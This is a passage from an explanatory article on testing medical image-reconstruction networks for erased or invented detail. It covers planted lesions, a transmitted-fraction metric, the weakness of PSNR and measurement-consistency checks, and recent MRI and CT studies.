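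If the output still shows the usual detail after that detail has been altered in the input, the network supplied it. This conclusion holds only if the altered detail was present in the input the network received, so a person or another method should be able to find it there.

If the change appears in the output, the network transmits details of that size and contrast. Smaller details may still disappear. The phone camera, for example, kept a grey square but covered it in lunar texture. Testers should therefore shrink or fade the mark until it disappears from the output, and report the size and contrast at which it disappears.

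### Hold out a whole category

This test requires retraining the network without one category, as in the brain-decoding experiments, and training a second network on the same number of examples with that category included.

A large drop compared with the second network means that the first one relied on having seen the category. The content of the outputs is more revealing than the size of the drop. If the outputs all belong to other familiar categories, the network is acting as a classifier.

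Good results on a category left out of training show that the network can go beyond its training categories, but similar categories may have helped. Training on horses, for example, could help with zebras. A component trained elsewhere, such as CLIP, may also have been trained on the missing category. People who can't retrain the network can instead test it on inputs that are unlikely to resemble anything in its training data, such as random combinations of simple solids.

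### Inspect the weights and disable parts

The most demanding test requires the network's weights and a lot of expert time. The tester looks for neurons that might hold the template and checks their role by resample ablation, as was done with Casper's digit classifier.

When this test succeeds, it reveals the cause of the behaviour and sometimes the template itself, which the other tests can't do. The tester can then predict which new inputs will fool the network and try them. Finding nothing is weak evidence that there is no template, because a network may store it as a drawing procedure, as the one trained on a single 7 did.

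### The transmitted fraction

When the output is an image, the transmitted fraction shows how much of a planted detail survives:

T = ⟨f(x + δ) − f(x), δ⟩ / ‖δ‖²

Here f is the network, x is the original image and δ is the planted mark. The angle brackets mean multiplying two images pixel by pixel and adding up the results, and ‖δ‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values of δ. T is 1 if the network copies its input perfectly, because the output then changes by exactly δ, and 0 if the network outputs a template, because the output doesn't change.

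Take a 64 by 64 image with brightness from 0 to 1, and raise a patch of 100 pixels by 0.2. Suppose the network's output rises by only 0.01 there. Then

T = (100 × 0.01 × 0.2) / (100 × 0.2²) = 0.2/4 = 0.05

The network has erased 95 per cent of the patch. If the output is otherwise perfect, each of the 100 pixels is wrong by 0.19 and the other 3,996 are right, so the mean squared error is

100 × 0.19² / 4,096 = 0.00088

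The standard quality score for images is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), measured in decibels (dB). For brightness from 0 to 1, it is 10 log₁₀(1/mean squared error), or about 30.5 dB here. An output that kept the whole patch but was wrong by 0.03 at every pixel would score almost the same. In a 512 by 512 image, erasing the same patch would give a PSNR of 48.6 dB.

Mai, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction*, give a formula for how much PSNR changes when software erases a lesion:

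|ΔPSNR| = 10 log₁₀(1 + p(r − 1))

where p is the lesion's share of the brain's volume, and r is how many times larger the mean squared error is inside the lesion than outside it. A small stroke of 100 mm³ takes up about 0.007 per cent of a 1.4-litre brain. Even if r is 100, erasing it changes PSNR by only 0.03 dB. This is a calculation rather than a measurement, but it shows how little an average score has to move when an important detail disappears.

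Testers with access to the weights can calculate which small marks the network suppresses most, rather than guessing. They can do this using the Jacobian J (the table of pixel-to-pixel responses), because T is approximately δᵀJδ/‖δ‖² for a small mark δ.

### Where the transmitted fraction misleads

T is undefined when the output is a label or a sentence, because there are no output pixels to compare with the mark. For a classifier or a vision-language model, the nearest equivalent is how often the answer changes correctly when the detail changes. A low rate isn't always a fault, since some tasks don't require the detail.

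T is also 0 for every method if the input lacks the detail, for instance because a blur removed it. Testers should therefore also measure T for a simple conventional method on the same data. If both values are near zero, the problem is probably in the data. In noisy images, even the best possible method may have a T below 1.

T measures only the part of the change in the output that has the shape and position of the mark. If the network moves the mark sideways by its full width, T is 0 even though the mark is visible. If the network copies the mark but also adds another one elsewhere, T is still 1. Looking at what remains after subtracting Tδ from the change in the output helps to detect both errors. For a diffusion model, the tester also has to use the same starting noise in both runs or average over many runs.

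### Planted details in medical scans

An MRI scanner records how strongly patterns of different widths are present in the body's image, and a CT scanner records X-ray views from many angles. Recording less shortens an MRI scan or reduces a CT scan's radiation dose, but software must then reconstruct the image from incomplete data. Networks do this well, but their mistakes can be serious. To test them, researchers add a detail to an image, simulate the scan and see what the network reconstructs.

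Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, a preprint of a 2020 journal article, did this with playing-card symbols and letters. They examined six networks, and used conventional methods on the same measurements to check that the task was possible. Ell 50, a CT network trained only on pictures of ellipses, lost every planted detail. An MRI network called DAGAN blurred them badly, and another called MRI-VN lost some detail, as it did elsewhere in the image. Deep MRI and AUTOMAP kept the details, although they had never seen such symbols in training. (A news report, AuntMinnieEurope's *Diagnostic errors may stem from AI-based reconstructions*, names only Deep MRI as an exception.)

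Antun and colleagues also searched for tiny changes to the input that would do the most damage. Deep MRI produced severe false structures from almost invisible changes. AUTOMAP gradually lost a planted heart as the disturbance grew. The sixth network, Med 50, which has the same design as Ell 50 but was trained on medical images, was less sensitive. The researchers noticed that networks that did well on one test tended to do badly on the other. This makes sense, because a network that ignores fine detail also ignores fine disturbances, and a network that gives the same output for every input isn't affected by disturbances at all.

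Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, replied that suitably trained networks are as robust as conventional methods. They trained more than 25 networks and searched for the most damaging noise for each one. Unlike Antun and colleagues, they also searched for the most damaging noise for the conventional method, total variation, which favours images with few changes in brightness. In every scenario, including real knee scans, at least some networks were as robust as total variation. Adding random noise to the training data was important, because without it one network's error rose sharply once the worst-case noise reached about 15 per cent of the signal.

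This is a good answer to the claim that networks are typically unstable, but the main experiments measured average error, which can hide a lost detail. Genzel and colleagues acknowledge this limit and note that even the winners of an MRI reconstruction contest missed some tiny signs of disease. Researchers also still disagree about stability. A review, *Deep Learning-Based Reconstruction for Cardiac MRI*, cites work by Darestani and colleagues in which conventional methods had similar problems. But *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) reports that imperceptible changes easily made networks invent structures, even though these networks incorporate the physics of the scanner.

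### Erased and invented lesions in recent work

More recent tests have focused on whether small details survive. In *Evaluating the resolution of AI-based accelerated MR reconstruction* (2026), Yu, Zeng and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration put either a short line or a pair of dots in simulated brain images. They then measured how well another network, which they had checked against four human observers, could tell the line from the dots.

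With only 6 per cent of the usual data, the reconstruction network's images had a PSNR of 33.5 dB, compared with 26.6 dB for a conventional method. But for marks 4 mm long, the observer's AUC was about 40 per cent lower than with a full scan, and for most mark lengths the network was no better than the conventional method. In one example, the network made a line look like two dots.

Abo Oraig (2026), in *Learned Regularization for Sparse-View CT*, measured retention, which is similar to the transmitted fraction but uses the contrast between a planted lesion and its surroundings. On simulated scans of MNIST digits, a reconstruction method built around a small network scored about 4 dB higher than total variation. But for one type of lesion, it retained 28 per cent of the contrast, while total variation retained 59 per cent.

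When Abo Oraig used the same network on pictures of clothing, retention rose to 99 per cent, but the method now also produced 0.43 false lesions per image. Total variation produced only 0.03, and lesions were still easier to detect with it. The network may have added some of the retained contrast itself. A network trained on clothing produced almost no false lesions on the same pictures, so the mismatch between the training data and the test pictures caused the problem.

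On real CT images, the network-based method detected planted lesions better than total variation in all nine conditions, significantly so in six, but it was never significantly better than a much simpler conventional method. Total variation did worse than that simpler method in all nine. Abo Oraig had tuned each method for the best PSNR, which may have made total variation lose some small details. Conventional methods can lose small details too, and *A signal detection model for quantifying over-regularization in non-linear image reconstruction* (2020) had already proposed tracking a small planted signal through one used for CT.

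In these tests, small lesions disappear more often than false ones appear, at least when the images resemble the training data. Khodakarami, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Does FLAIR super-resolution erase or hallucinate small white-matter lesions?*, used real lesions instead of planted ones. They took detailed brain scans of 29 people with 2,597 lesions, simulated the thicker slices common in hospitals, and used software to restore the detail. The best method lost 24 per cent of the lesions detectable in the original scans at a slice thickness of 3 mm and 38 per cent at 5 mm, and it added few false ones. The restored scans still showed more lesions than the thick slices did, so the software was worth using but couldn't replace a detailed scan.

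*One Step Is Optimal* (2026) reports a similar pattern for networks that remove noise from low-dose CT scans. At the highest lesion contrast tested, lesions were harder to detect after noise removal in all 27 runs, with no clear increase in false lesions.

Invented detail does occur in hospital use. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) cites a clinical study of Deep Resolve Boost, a commercial MRI network. Image quality was as good as or better than normal in 95.7 per cent of the accelerated sequences, yet 84.8 per cent contained new artefacts. Some of these artefacts looked like signs of disease in areas where other scans showed no lesion.

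Studies in which radiologists look for real disease are more reassuring. *Diagnostic assessment of artificial intelligence reconstruction on accelerated prostate MRI* found no significant loss in cancer detection when scans were six times faster, but detection trended downward (p = 0.08), so the result doesn't rule out a loss. In *Super-resolution deep learning reconstruction improves brain MRI quality and detection of metastases*, radiologists' average detection score was 0.842 with a newer network and 0.797 with an older one, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms. Such studies are scarce. Mai and colleagues reviewed 263 papers on brain MRI reconstruction and found only 18 that recorded both an image-quality score and an assessment by radiologists on the same data.

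### Checking the output against the measurements

Developers often defend a reconstruction by showing that it agrees with the scanner's data. They pass the output back through the scanner's equations and compare the result with the actual measurements. If A stands for the equations, y for the measurements and x̂ for the output, the relative error is

‖Ax̂ − y‖ / ‖y‖

An error well above the noise level means that the output contradicts something the scanner measured or that the equations describe the scanner poorly. If the error is within the noise level, the output is consistent with the measurements, but other images could be too.

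Suppose a scanner measures only the sum of two neighbouring pixels. In healthy tissue, both pixels are 0.2. A lesion raises the right one to 0.8, so the scanner records 1.0.

| Output (left, right) | Sum | Passes the check? | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.8 (correct) | 1.0 | Yes | 1 |
| 0.5, 0.5 (lesion blurred) | 1.0 | Yes | 0.5 |
| 0.8, 0.2 (lesion in the wrong place) | 1.0 | Yes | 0 |
| 0.2, 0.2 (lesion erased) | 0.4 | No | 0 |

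The check catches the output with no lesion because the lesion changed the sum. But a lesion that brightened one pixel by 0.1 and darkened the other by 0.1 would leave the sum unchanged, so a network could erase or invent it and still pass.

The same is true of real scanners. Any output can be split into two parts:

x̂ = A⁺Ax̂ + (I − A⁺A)x̂

A⁺, the pseudoinverse of A, turns measurements into the smallest image that fits them as well as possible, and the identity I leaves an image unchanged. In the two-pixel example, A⁺A replaces both pixels with their average. The second part of the output, such as (−0.3, 0.3) for the correct image, gives zero when passed through A, so the network can put anything there without affecting the check. *On Hallucinations in Tomographic Image Reconstruction*, by Bhadra and colleagues, introduced the idea of looking for invented detail in this part.

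The unmeasured part of the image can be large. In Abo Oraig's digit experiments, scans from 20 angles left 79 of the 784 independent directions in the image unmeasured and another 240 only weakly measured. Faster scans usually make this part larger, so the check becomes less informative as the network has to supply more of the image. A phone camera that drew craters on a blurred moon would also pass the check, provided that blurring the result again removed them.

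Enforcing agreement with the measurements during reconstruction still helps. In *FORCE-Interior* (2026), which tested a CT method on 20 images with known lesions, removing this step markedly increased the errors in lesion contrast. But this step can't determine what the scanner didn't measure. *HalluGen* (2025) generates realistic false details that agree with the measurements, so that developers can test their detection methods on them.

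*DM4CT* (2026) separates the two parts for several diffusion models used in CT. The model that enforced agreement most strongly had the least content in the unmeasured part, but it introduced new distortions. Unmeasured content isn't necessarily wrong, because the correct image has some too. Separating the parts also requires the raw data, which commercial MRI systems don't export, according to Mai and colleagues.

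Researchers can estimate how far wrong an output that fits the measurements could be, even without knowing the correct image. Iagaru and colleagues search a collection of realistic images for pairs that differ visibly but would give the same measurements, within the noise. If the most different pair differs only slightly, no realistic output that passes the check can be far wrong, provided the collection is representative. If one image in a pair has a lesion and the other doesn't, determining which is right requires more data from the patient.
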